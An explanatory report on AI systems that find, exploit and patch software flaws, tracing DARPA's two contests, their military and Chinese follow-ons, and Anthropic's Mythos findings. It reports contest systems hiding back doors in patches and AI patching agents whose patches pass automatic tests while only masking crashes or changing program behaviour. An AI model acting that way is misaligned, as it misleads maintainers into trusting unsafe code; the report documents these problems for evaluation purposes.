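Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs and had the fewest of its own exploited, yet it came third. Its builders, the hacking group Shellphish from the University of California, Santa Barbara, had set it to patch everything because they expected successful attacks on about 70 percent of the programs. The systems exploited only 20 of the 82. Shellphish estimates that its system lost about 17,000 points to downtime and would have won if it had patched only the programs it could exploit itself. Mayhem broke down about halfway through and did nothing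 for most of the second half, but it still scored fairly well during that time.

The blogger fuzyll (2016), who had played a small part in his employer's entry, calculated from DARPA's data that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points and come third. Shellphish used a similar method and estimated that such a system would have scored 255,678, also enough for third place. Both estimates assume that the idle system would have faced only attacks that worked against at least one competitor. It might have scored lower, because some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched.

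By a rough estimate from the same data, patching every program could have produced a net gain in points, but only if the patches arrived early and rarely failed. Attacks would have succeeded against the idle system in 259 of 1,422 program-rounds (one program in play for one round). Perfect patches would therefore have saved it at most 25,900 points, while installing one for each of the 82 programs would have lost it about 16,400.

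Mechanical Phish's patches failed fairly often. It patched 78 programs and had to withdraw the patches for 17, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. Fewer than 2 percent of its patches had failed in Team Shellphish's tests before the final. Hospitals and utilities that wait before installing a patch are worried about this kind of surprise. But the game probably made waiting look wiser than it is, because a break-in only halved a team's defensive points for the round, whereas a hospital can't get stolen patient records back.

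The results also give some evidence of how often two searchers find the same flaw. The seven systems' counts of exploited programs add up to 53 but cover only 20 different programs, so an average of 2.65 systems exploited each one. All seven used the same free fuzzer, which may have increased the overlap. The systems could also copy attacks they saw in the network traffic, so the overlap isn't a reliable measure of independent rediscovery.

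### What the setting made easy

The contest proved that machines could find, exploit and patch flaws without human help in programs they had never seen. Mechanical Phish found a planted version of a difficult bug in the mail program Sendmail. Researchers had published papers asking why tools couldn't find the original. Xandra found a flaw that the organizers hadn't known about.

Real software is harder to handle than the contest's programs. Every contest program was guaranteed to contain a flaw, so the systems never had to decide when to stop looking. The programs were also much smaller than most real network services. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubted that their own patching tool would give satisfactory results on large or complex programs.

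Many of the patches added general protections that made flaws harder to exploit, without correcting the flaws themselves. The organizers had wanted each system to correct the particular flaw, and had expected the penalty for slowing a program down to discourage general protections. But they had also padded the programs with unnecessary data and calculations, because otherwise the smallest change to a very small program could ruin its score. Teams learned to remove the padding and used the time saved to offset the slowdown from general protections. Several teams also hid back doors in their patches, so that a rival who copied one would be open to attack. No rival did, but a maintainer who receives a patch from an unfamiliar machine would have to consider that it might contain a back door.

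The contest's biggest omission was patch lag. The referee put patches into service within minutes, without having to persuade a maintainer or wait for a supplier's approval, as a water utility might. The contest therefore couldn't show whether automatic patching would protect organizations that install fixes slowly.

Some of the technology already worked on ordinary software. In a separate study that Brumley describes, Mayhem spent an average of five minutes on each of 37,391 programs from Debian, a free version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that gave control of a command line, at about $21 per exploit. But Brumley reports no patches from this search for flaws.

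### Mayhem against people

Mayhem then competed against 14 human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference held in Las Vegas at the same time. Mike Walker, who ran the program for DARPA, said in the agency's announcement of the Cyber Grand Challenge results that any finish except last "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team just ahead of it and 113,555 for the winners.

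Brumley writes that Mayhem was ahead of some of the human teams for two of the three days. This is less impressive than it sounds, because DEF CON's organizers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format so that Mayhem, the winning machine, could take part. The human teams also played on DARPA's simplified system, under rules that had given even an idle machine a respectable score.

Shellphish, the only group to qualify for both contests, got a more promising result. Its members gave Mechanical Phish the inputs they used to explore each program, and the system used them as starting points for its own search. This led it to flaws deep in the programs that it couldn't have found alone. The combined team finished tenth, and more than half of the flaws it found came from the system building on human input.

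### From the stage to the Pentagon

Mayhem moved into defense work within about a year. Eversden (2020), reporting for C4ISRNET, describes more than three years of prototyping with military users, followed in April 2020 by a five-year contract from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. ForAllSecure (2020) valued the contract at "up to $45 million". The military users included an Air Force cyber test group, an Air Force cyberspace operations squadron, the Navy's ship-systems command and an Army research center. They used Mayhem to look for flaws in weapon systems' software.

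The Mayhem product did less than the version that competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Brumley had set aside Mayhem's offensive abilities because he thought defense was more important, according to WIRED's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon* (2020). The product doesn't seem to have kept automatic patching either. The description of DIU's *Automated Vulnerability Detection & Remediation (VOLTRON)* covers finding zero-days and generating tests but doesn't mention writing patches, despite the word "remediation" in the title. Cary wrote in 2021 that the technology wasn't trustworthy enough to patch software by itself.

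Even the flaw-finding part took years of extra work. ForAllSecure went through ten versions of Mayhem during the prototyping and added tutorials for its users. A contest entry "only has to work for the developers", Brumley told Eversden, while customers have to install a product repeatedly at unfamiliar sites. The company later renamed itself Mayhem Security, and in November 2025 Bugcrowd, a firm that organizes outside hackers to test software, bought it. It had 11 employees at the time, according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*.

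DARPA split the problem among three programs. Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS) had people and machines search for flaws together, much as Shellphish had done at DEF CON. Assured Micropatching dealt with repairs, and Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems dealt with automated responses to hostile systems. Cary thought that this separation reduced the public incentive to build complete systems and left the cybersecurity community without a focal point for the technology. Schneier (2022), in *Robot Hacking Games*, found it inexplicable that DARPA had never repeated the Cyber Grand Challenge, although Cary explains that the agency uses such challenges to evaluate a field once rather than every year. DARPA returned to the format in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge.

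### China's Robot Hacking Games

Chinese officials had followed the contest since 2014. Cary traces much of their interest to Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a government think tank, who called Mayhem's brief lead over human teams the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity". The AlphaGo program had beaten a world champion at the board game Go a few months earlier. In 2017 Xu urged China to speed up work on autonomous systems for repair, offense and defense.

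China held its first Robot Hacking Game in Wuhan later that year and copied even the colored lights on the Cyber Grand Challenge's server racks. The Ministry of Education, the Central Cyberspace Administration and the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, supervised the event. The National University of Defense Technology, a military academy, beat 21 other teams. By 2021 China had held at least seven such competitions, or a dozen counting preliminary rounds.

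Cary calls the intelligence service's motive unclear. Some of the 13th Bureau's regional offices run hacking operations, but the bureau also handles ordinary cybersecurity for government agencies. He has fewer doubts about the military. The PLA Information Engineering University, which oversaw a later competition, belonged to the department responsible for military hacking. In 2021 a laboratory under the military's weapons development department ran another competition, which paired two people with an automated system, the same idea as CHESS.

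Cary doesn't document any real attack that used a tool from these games. He infers that state hackers would adopt good tools, partly because *MIT Technology Review* had reported that the Chinese government took an iPhone exploit from a different hacking contest and used it against Uyghurs. Chinese ministries and the military also use hacking contests in general to spot talent for offensive and defensive work, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

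### Who ended up with the technology

DARPA released all the code that the systems produced in the final, and Shellphish published the whole of Mechanical Phish. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, wanted more than this. It phoned and emailed American researchers after the final, hoping to acquire their technology, according to CyberScoop's *Huawei tried to acquire technology from the winners of the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2017).

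The result that spread most easily was the knowledge that such a machine could work at all. A government that pays for a public demonstration should expect its rivals to see it, and this knowledge reached Chinese policymakers without anyone stealing or buying anything. China held its own contest about a year after the final. DARPA isn't solely responsible for this, since AlphaGo and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack also shaped Xu's views, and China might have funded the same research anyway.

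Working systems were harder to transfer. A source told Cary that one Chinese team in the 2017 game had just copied open-source code from a Cyber Grand Challenge participant and hoped it would work, and the team didn't win. ForAllSecure had its own system and the people who built it, but still needed years to make it usable at military sites. The sponsor's lead in 2016 came mostly from this kind of expertise, and the lead would be smaller for a tool that outsiders could run with little skill.

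## How well did the AI Cyber Challenge systems find and fix flaws?

DARPA's goal for the AI Cyber Challenge was the same as for its 2016 contest, but this time the systems had to work on real open-source software. Teams could also use large language models, which the 2016 teams didn't have. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest. The health research agency ARPA-H joined in March 2024, according to its article *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. *Hack to the Future*, Woeste's article for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), puts the prize money at $30.5 million.

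Forty-two teams entered. After the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven finalists and gave each $2 million. In the final, their systems ran for about 143 hours with nobody allowed to intervene. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved language models and the files the teams needed to build them, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical paper.

The most detailed account of the final is *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who studied all seven systems' code and the organizers' records. Several of these researchers belonged to the winning team and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the contest, so they had unusually good access but also a stake in how the results look.

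### Points for repair

The organizers planted 63 flaws in copies of 24 open-source projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The projects ranged from a photo-data library with 16,000 lines of code to the network analyzer Wireshark, with 4.9 million. In 16 of the 48 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, a system received a recent change to the code and had to work out whether it had introduced a flaw, as a maintainer does before accepting a change. Most of the planted flaws were handmade imitations of old, publicly known ones, so that a language model couldn't simply reproduce a memorized fix.

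A system could submit four kinds of work.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Demonstration (an input that makes the program fail) | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Judgment on whether another tool's report of a flaw is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Link between findings that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organizers based these values on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. A demonstration proves that a flaw exists, but the developer still has to repair it. Submissions lose points for wrong links because they send the developer looking in the wrong place.

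A demonstration, patch or judgment earned full points if it came immediately and half if it came just before the deadline. The organizers then multiplied a system's points on each challenge by a factor that depended on accuracy. The examples that Zhang and colleagues give fit this formula:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the share of the system's submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost none of its points, one that was right half the time lost about 6 percent, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent. A maintainer would probably be much less forgiving of someone whose patches were wrong half the time.

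The scoring pushed teams toward repair. Across all seven teams, patches earned about 42 percent of the points before penalties, demonstrations 29 percent and links 26 percent. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for demonstrations, but it missed most of the points it could have earned for patches because of a bug in its patch-submission code, and it finished sixth.

In the semifinal, a system had to demonstrate a flaw itself before it could get credit for patching it, which hurt systems that were good at patching but bad at searching. The organizers learned from this, and in the final they tested each patch against every team's demonstrations. Unlike in 2016, teams earned no points for breaking into a rival's computer, and a demonstration only had to make a program fail, which is usually much easier than taking control of it. The contest therefore rewarded offensive work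 less than its predecessor did, although an attacker could also use a tool that finds crashes.

### Many methods or a few

The winning team, Team Atlanta, drew its members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Its system, Atlantis, included any method that found something the others missed. Several independent flaw-finders passed promising inputs to one another, and eight different agents (language models that can use tools and decide on their next step) wrote patches. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* explains that a single patching agent became complex and brittle as the team tried to extend it to more cases. With several agents, the system could discard any patch that failed to compile, broke the project's tests or left the crash in place.

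Other teams chose simpler designs. Trail of Bits, a New York security company that came second, divided the work into fixed steps, used language models only where older tools fell short, and avoided the most expensive models. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, a small academic team, built its system largely from 23 strategies for prompting language models, and AI wrote more than 90 percent of the code. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on traditional fuzzing. Theori, a company that came third, let language models direct most of the work and used their failed attempts as starting points for fuzzing.

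The teams also differed in how cautiously they submitted patches. Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Shellphish patched only flaws they had demonstrated, while Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse sometimes patched suspected flaws they had not demonstrated. This can fix a flaw that is easy to spot but hard to trigger, though the system then has no crash to test its patch against. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) suggests that patching strategy was probably the most important factor in the ranking, but the records Zhang and colleagues examined suggest that reliability mattered more.

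### How many flaws the systems found

In August 2025 the organizers announced, and CyberScoop reported, that the systems had found 77 percent of the planted flaws (54 of 70) and patched 61 percent (43 of 70). The organizers later determined that the final had contained only 63 planted flaws, so the corrected version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86 and 68 percent for the same numbers of flaws found and patched.

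DARPA also describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that teams identified. This is a mistake, since 43 is 68 percent of the flaws planted but 80 percent of those found. The table compares the final with the semifinal. It uses the corrected total and the award-ceremony slides by Andrew Carney, who ran the program for DARPA (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*).

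| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Most of the improvement came from finding more flaws. If the finalists had patched the same share of the flaws they found as in the semifinal, they would still have patched about 37. But the comparison is rough, because the organizers changed the rules, the budgets and most of the software between the two rounds.

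The 54 and 43 are also combined totals for seven systems, so someone who installs one system shouldn't expect the same results. Team Atlanta's system submitted 43 correct demonstrations and 31 correct patches, not counting duplicates, and no other system submitted more of either.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18, 6 in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct flaws, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste counts 27. The counts probably differ mostly because they come from different stages of a long checking process, in which people had to decide whether each crash was reproducible and whether two crashes had the same cause. None of the three sources reconciles its count with the others.

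Some of the 27 problems in the highest count turned out not to matter for security, although engineers at Ada Logics, a security firm, had reproduced all of them before anyone reported them to maintainers. The maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, tell users to expect any kind of error when the library processes a document, so they don't treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Woeste suggests that future systems should read a project's security policy before reporting anything to it.

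OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had already found one of the 27, and maintainers had fixed others before the reports reached them. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had given projects new test programs for fuzzing, which then found the same bugs.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared this with bug bounties, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define this as the cost per "task success", meaning any successful demonstration, patch, judgment or link. Each of the seven teams could therefore have several successes from one flaw.

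Carney gives total spending in the final as $359,000, of which $82,000 went to language models and most of the rest to rented computing power. At $152 per success, this would pay for about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and their accuracy figures imply that about 430 of these were correct, which works out to about $830 each. The $152 figure therefore seems to include duplicates. Lacrosse's system alone sent more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw, which would be about half of all the successes if the organizers counted them.

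The total comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws found, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched. These figures are too high as estimates of the cost of running one system, because seven teams were searching the same software. The table shows what each team spent and how many of its patches were correct, again without duplicates. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Team | Final score | Spending | Patches submitted | Correct | Spending per correct patch |
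|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 37 | 83.8% | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 24 | 79.2% | $2,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 63 | 31.7% | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 60 | 23.3% | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 | 100% | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 4 | 75.0% | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 3 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

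A few thousand dollars per correct patch may still be a good price for widely used software. But the spending column doesn't include the years of work that went into the systems, or the time people would need to sort good patches from bad. Only about half of the 202 patches in the table were correct. Theori spent the least per correct patch, but a maintainer would have had to reject 43 of its patches to find the 20 correct ones.

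Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of its wrong submissions. Before penalties it had about 227 points to Trail of Bits's 220, but it lost 16 for inaccuracy and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Most of its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, so its usual accuracy was probably higher than its overall 31.7 percent.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early in the seven-phase final, but Trail of Bits stopped gaining ground after the third phase and Theori after the fourth. The likely cause was a third-phase Wireshark challenge whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly. Even the winning system failed on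 every challenge from one Java project without reporting an error.

Team Atlanta similarly writes that the contest required "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new methods. Its system kept working through all seven phases, while several rivals' systems didn't. It also cost the most to run, and Theori earned the most points per dollar. So the ranking doesn't show that combining many methods is better than a simple design.

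Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by running ordinary fuzzing, without a language model. They gave each test program 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the search three times. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall. They note that the organizers made some of the C flaws easy to find in order to test patching and the sorting of duplicates.

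The seven systems together found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this advantage to language models, which could work out from the code what a valid input looks like. A fuzzer that changes a PDF file at random mostly produces broken files, which the program rejects before reaching the flaw. But 15 of the 22 flaws were in challenges where the systems were given a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. The result is therefore stronger evidence that these systems could check new code than that they could clean up old code.

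Fuzzing also found some flaws that many systems missed, often for mundane reasons. One flaw crashed the program only the second time it processed the input. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems tried it only once and so discarded a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three.

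### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested two patching agents outside the contest. One was a simple agent taken from Team Atlanta's system, and the other was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running a model that the teams could have used. For each flaw, the agents received an input that triggered it and a report of the crash. A computer checked whether the patched program compiled, passed the project's tests and no longer crashed on the input. Two experts then reviewed every patch that passed.

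The experts rejected 26 of the simple agent's 57 patches (46 percent) and 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38 percent). That left 31 and 33 correct patches, one per flaw fixed. The finalists patched 16 planted flaws that neither agent could, but failed on nine that at least one agent patched. Even the most accurate finalists with a substantial number of patches, Atlanta and Trail of Bits, got 16 and 21 percent wrong. Shellphish got all 11 of its patches right, perhaps partly because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, though the flaws it patched may also have been easier.

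Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. For instance, if a program gets stuck in an endless loop, an agent might limit the number of repetitions and leave the faulty loop in place. Other patches changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colors at the edges, and the project's tests didn't check for this.

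Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, and reviewing them took a person-week. If a week of a security expert's time costs $4,000, the review cost more than thirty times as much as the patches. Each patch took about 45 minutes to review, which volunteer maintainers would have to add to their existing work. A program that pays only for finding flaws and generating patches therefore leaves the most expensive part, the review, to the maintainers.

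In February 2026, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* tested ten combinations of coding agents and models on the same 63 flaws. The best combinations correctly patched about 45, slightly more than all seven finalists had managed together half a year earlier. The comparison favors the agents, which received the crashing inputs and didn't have to handle dozens of challenges at once. Still, the result suggests that the patching part of DARPA's investment quickly became dated, because anyone could soon buy a general agent that patched about as well.

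The share of wrong patches fell more slowly. Among patches that passed every automatic check, reviewers found 20 to 40 percent wrong, depending on the agent. They classified the faults in 145 wrong patches, some of which had more than one fault.

| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke something the program should do | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and not the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
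| Used an unsuitable function or type of data | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

A patch that treats only the symptom can harm defenders by leaving the program open to attack while its maintainer believes it is safe. If a patch breaks a working feature, cautious organizations have another reason to delay installing the next one.

Team Atlanta collected patches from several agents and had another agent choose the one most likely to be correct. The chosen patches were usually better than those of any single agent, and three candidates generally worked about as well as ten. A correct patch tends to be easy to recognize when compared with one that adds needless checks or changes unrelated code.

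### Results since May 2026

Research published since then has mostly confirmed that automatic tests make patching tools look better than they are. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password tested two leading models on six recent flaws in real software. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no other unwanted changes. Both models had a low success rate. The researchers conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to change a program's behavior, add new flaws or hide old ones than to fix known flaws.

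This conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The researchers picked six particularly complex flaws, and in some trials they deliberately gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. A maintainer fixing a simple flaw, like Barograph's missing length check, should expect better results. Still, the flaws that matter most may well be complex, and real bug reports are often incomplete or incorrect too.

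A model's training data may also include the patch for a flaw it is tested on. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a benchmark of the same name, published by Shen and colleagues in September 2026, in which agents reproduced the developers' own patches from memory in about one fix in four. Counting a flaw as fixed whenever the crash disappeared inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average, so an agent with a reported rate of 55 percent would have fixed about 30 percent. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) likewise reports that benchmark scores often fail to distinguish between stopping a crash and fixing the bug. The AI Cyber Challenge's handmade flaws are less vulnerable to memorization, but this advantage will shrink as the organizers release the challenges and later models train on them.

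Specialized patching systems are still improving. *Prism* (2026) describes a system in which several teams of agents work on the same repair. The system fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, many more than the systems its developers compared it with. It fixed only 13 of the 21 flaws whose crash reports didn't mention the part of the code that needed changing. Its overall rate of 84 percent can't be compared directly with the finalists' 68 percent, because it was tested on a larger set of flaws than the 63 planted in the final.

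### After the prizes

DARPA had required the finalists to release their systems as open source, which also made them available to attackers. Four teams released theirs on the day of the announcement, and the others followed. But *OSS-CRS* (March 2026) described all seven systems as largely unusable by anyone but the teams that had built them, because each depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer existed. Ordinary projects also couldn't afford the teams' budgets of hundreds of dollars or more per challenge.

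OSS-CRS is a free framework meant to solve this problem by letting people run parts of the systems on their own computers, combine them and set a spending limit. OpenSSF adopted it in April 2026, as Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. Diecks cites Team Atlanta's count of wrong patches as a reason to keep people involved, and OpenSSF plans to help check reports and patches before they reach maintainers.

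DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million, up to $200,000 per team, for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By the time this program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and the government had paid out $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is an average of $10,000 per flaw. It covers prize money, not the cost of running the systems, but it is closer than $152 to what the government paid per flaw in software that people use.

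Some of the teams kept searching, and Woeste reports results for two of them. Fuzzing Brain had found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of these flaws and patched 36. Team Atlanta had used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. Maintainers had fixed nine of those and were working on eight more. Overall, they had fixed about half of the flaws the two teams found. Some of the rest may be recent or unimportant, but others are probably waiting for a maintainer with time to deal with them.

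Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to respond. DARPA has introduced the teams to operators and their suppliers and briefed industry councils, including one for health care. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organizations to search for flaws. Some operators don't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others think their own security staff are enough. Some are interested but can't get permission, which Nighswander called the biggest limitation so far.

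Carney says his conversations with operators tend to focus on testing patches, since many operators run customized equipment on which a faulty update could do real damage. The contest systems had to check their own patches, so their tools for doing so might help. But these checks were the same kind that let many wrong patches through, and they tested the open-source program rather than the equipment it runs on.

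The most successful of these partnerships so far is in health care, where Trail of Bits works with the Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown, an engineer at the company, said the project had fixed many of them with help from hospitals and their suppliers. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for this work because the contest had provided readable source code, while manufacturers typically supply a device's software in machine-readable binary form.

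Operators who never talk to DARPA may still benefit, because their suppliers often build open-source packages into equipment. If Team Atlanta finds a flaw in such a package and the maintainer fixes it, the supplier can include the fix in its next update, which the operator must then install.

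## What can AI models now do with software flaws?

The contest systems relied on years of engineering around language models, but by 2026 a general-purpose model with simpler tools could find large numbers of flaws. Researchers had first tested models on known flaws. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions, but only 7 percent without them, so it was much better at using a flaw than at finding one. In November 2024 Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found an unknown flaw in the database SQLite, and the developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than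 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high severity.

AI models have become better at finding, proving, exploiting and repairing software flaws, but repair has fallen behind, mostly because it still takes a lot of human time.

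### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly finishing a similar model in April, also for a small group of companies (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

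Anthropic's first three examples involve flaws that maintainers had already patched. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was 16 years old and in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic writes that Mythos made nearly all of its discoveries, and developed many of the exploits, without human steering.

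The partners search their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects. When Anthropic published the first results on May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of these numbers yet, because Anthropic and its partners are withholding the details until users have had time to install fixes.

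The evidence on the open-source scans is better. By May, Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these. Most of the reviewers worked for six security firms that Anthropic had engaged, though Anthropic checked a few findings itself. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical. The 90.6 percent applies only to findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, and the rate for the other 16,800 or so could be higher or lower.

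The table compares these early results with figures from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports. The May figures for reports and patches come from an earlier copy of that dashboard's numbers, posted to the mailing list of the security project Openwall (2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those rated serious) | 6,376 |
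| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November column includes findings from other Claude models. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, most of those flaws would still have had no known patch five months later.

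Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The other 1,862 had gone through the review firms. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, so about 4,100 had not reached maintainers by this route. Anthropic attributes this to limited capacity. Some of these findings will be duplicates, but the rest are real flaws that an attacker with a similar model might find before the maintainer hears about them.

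### What counts as valid

Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach in practice. The company suggests that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

Maintainers also rate flaws as less severe than the model does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that, among published findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, suspects that the model applies a generic scale without enough information about each program. This seems plausible, since the maintainer is more likely to know whether anyone uses the faulty part.

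Some of the flaws were already known when Anthropic reported them. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had already patched. VulnCheck notes that in one case, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,670 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on November 2.

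That is about 23 percent, slightly above the rediscovery rate that Herr, Schneier and Morris found in 2017. It would be good news for defenders if AI searchers really overlapped this much, but some of Anthropic's duplicates may repeat its own findings. The number of duplicates also jumped from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which looks more like a backlog being recorded than a sudden wave of rediscovery.

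### Firefox's 271 flaws

The Firefox results are probably the best public evidence that Mythos can find many serious flaws, because Mozilla, the browser's maker, checked and fixed them itself. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that the model had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. High severity means that normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw.

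Mozilla groups the flaws it finds internally under shared CVE numbers, so the 271 flaws from Mythos don't each have their own. Three collective entries cover 316 flaws in Firefox 150, including those 271. The grouping is for record-keeping and doesn't reflect severity. Three flaws that Anthropic had reported to Mozilla earlier, as an outside reporter, each got their own number.

CVE counts can therefore badly understate what AI finds. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of those published in 2026 up to early November, and takes this as a sign that the project has underperformed. By that method, the 271 Firefox flaws would count as three at most.

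Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, but the newer model accounts for only part of the increase. Between the two releases, Mozilla had built its own system for running AI models on its code, and the developers name this system and better models as the two main reasons for the improvement. In earlier experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be practical. The new system lets a model run tests, so it can prove a suspected flaw or drop it. Much of the progress in proving flaws seems to come from letting models check their own findings this way.

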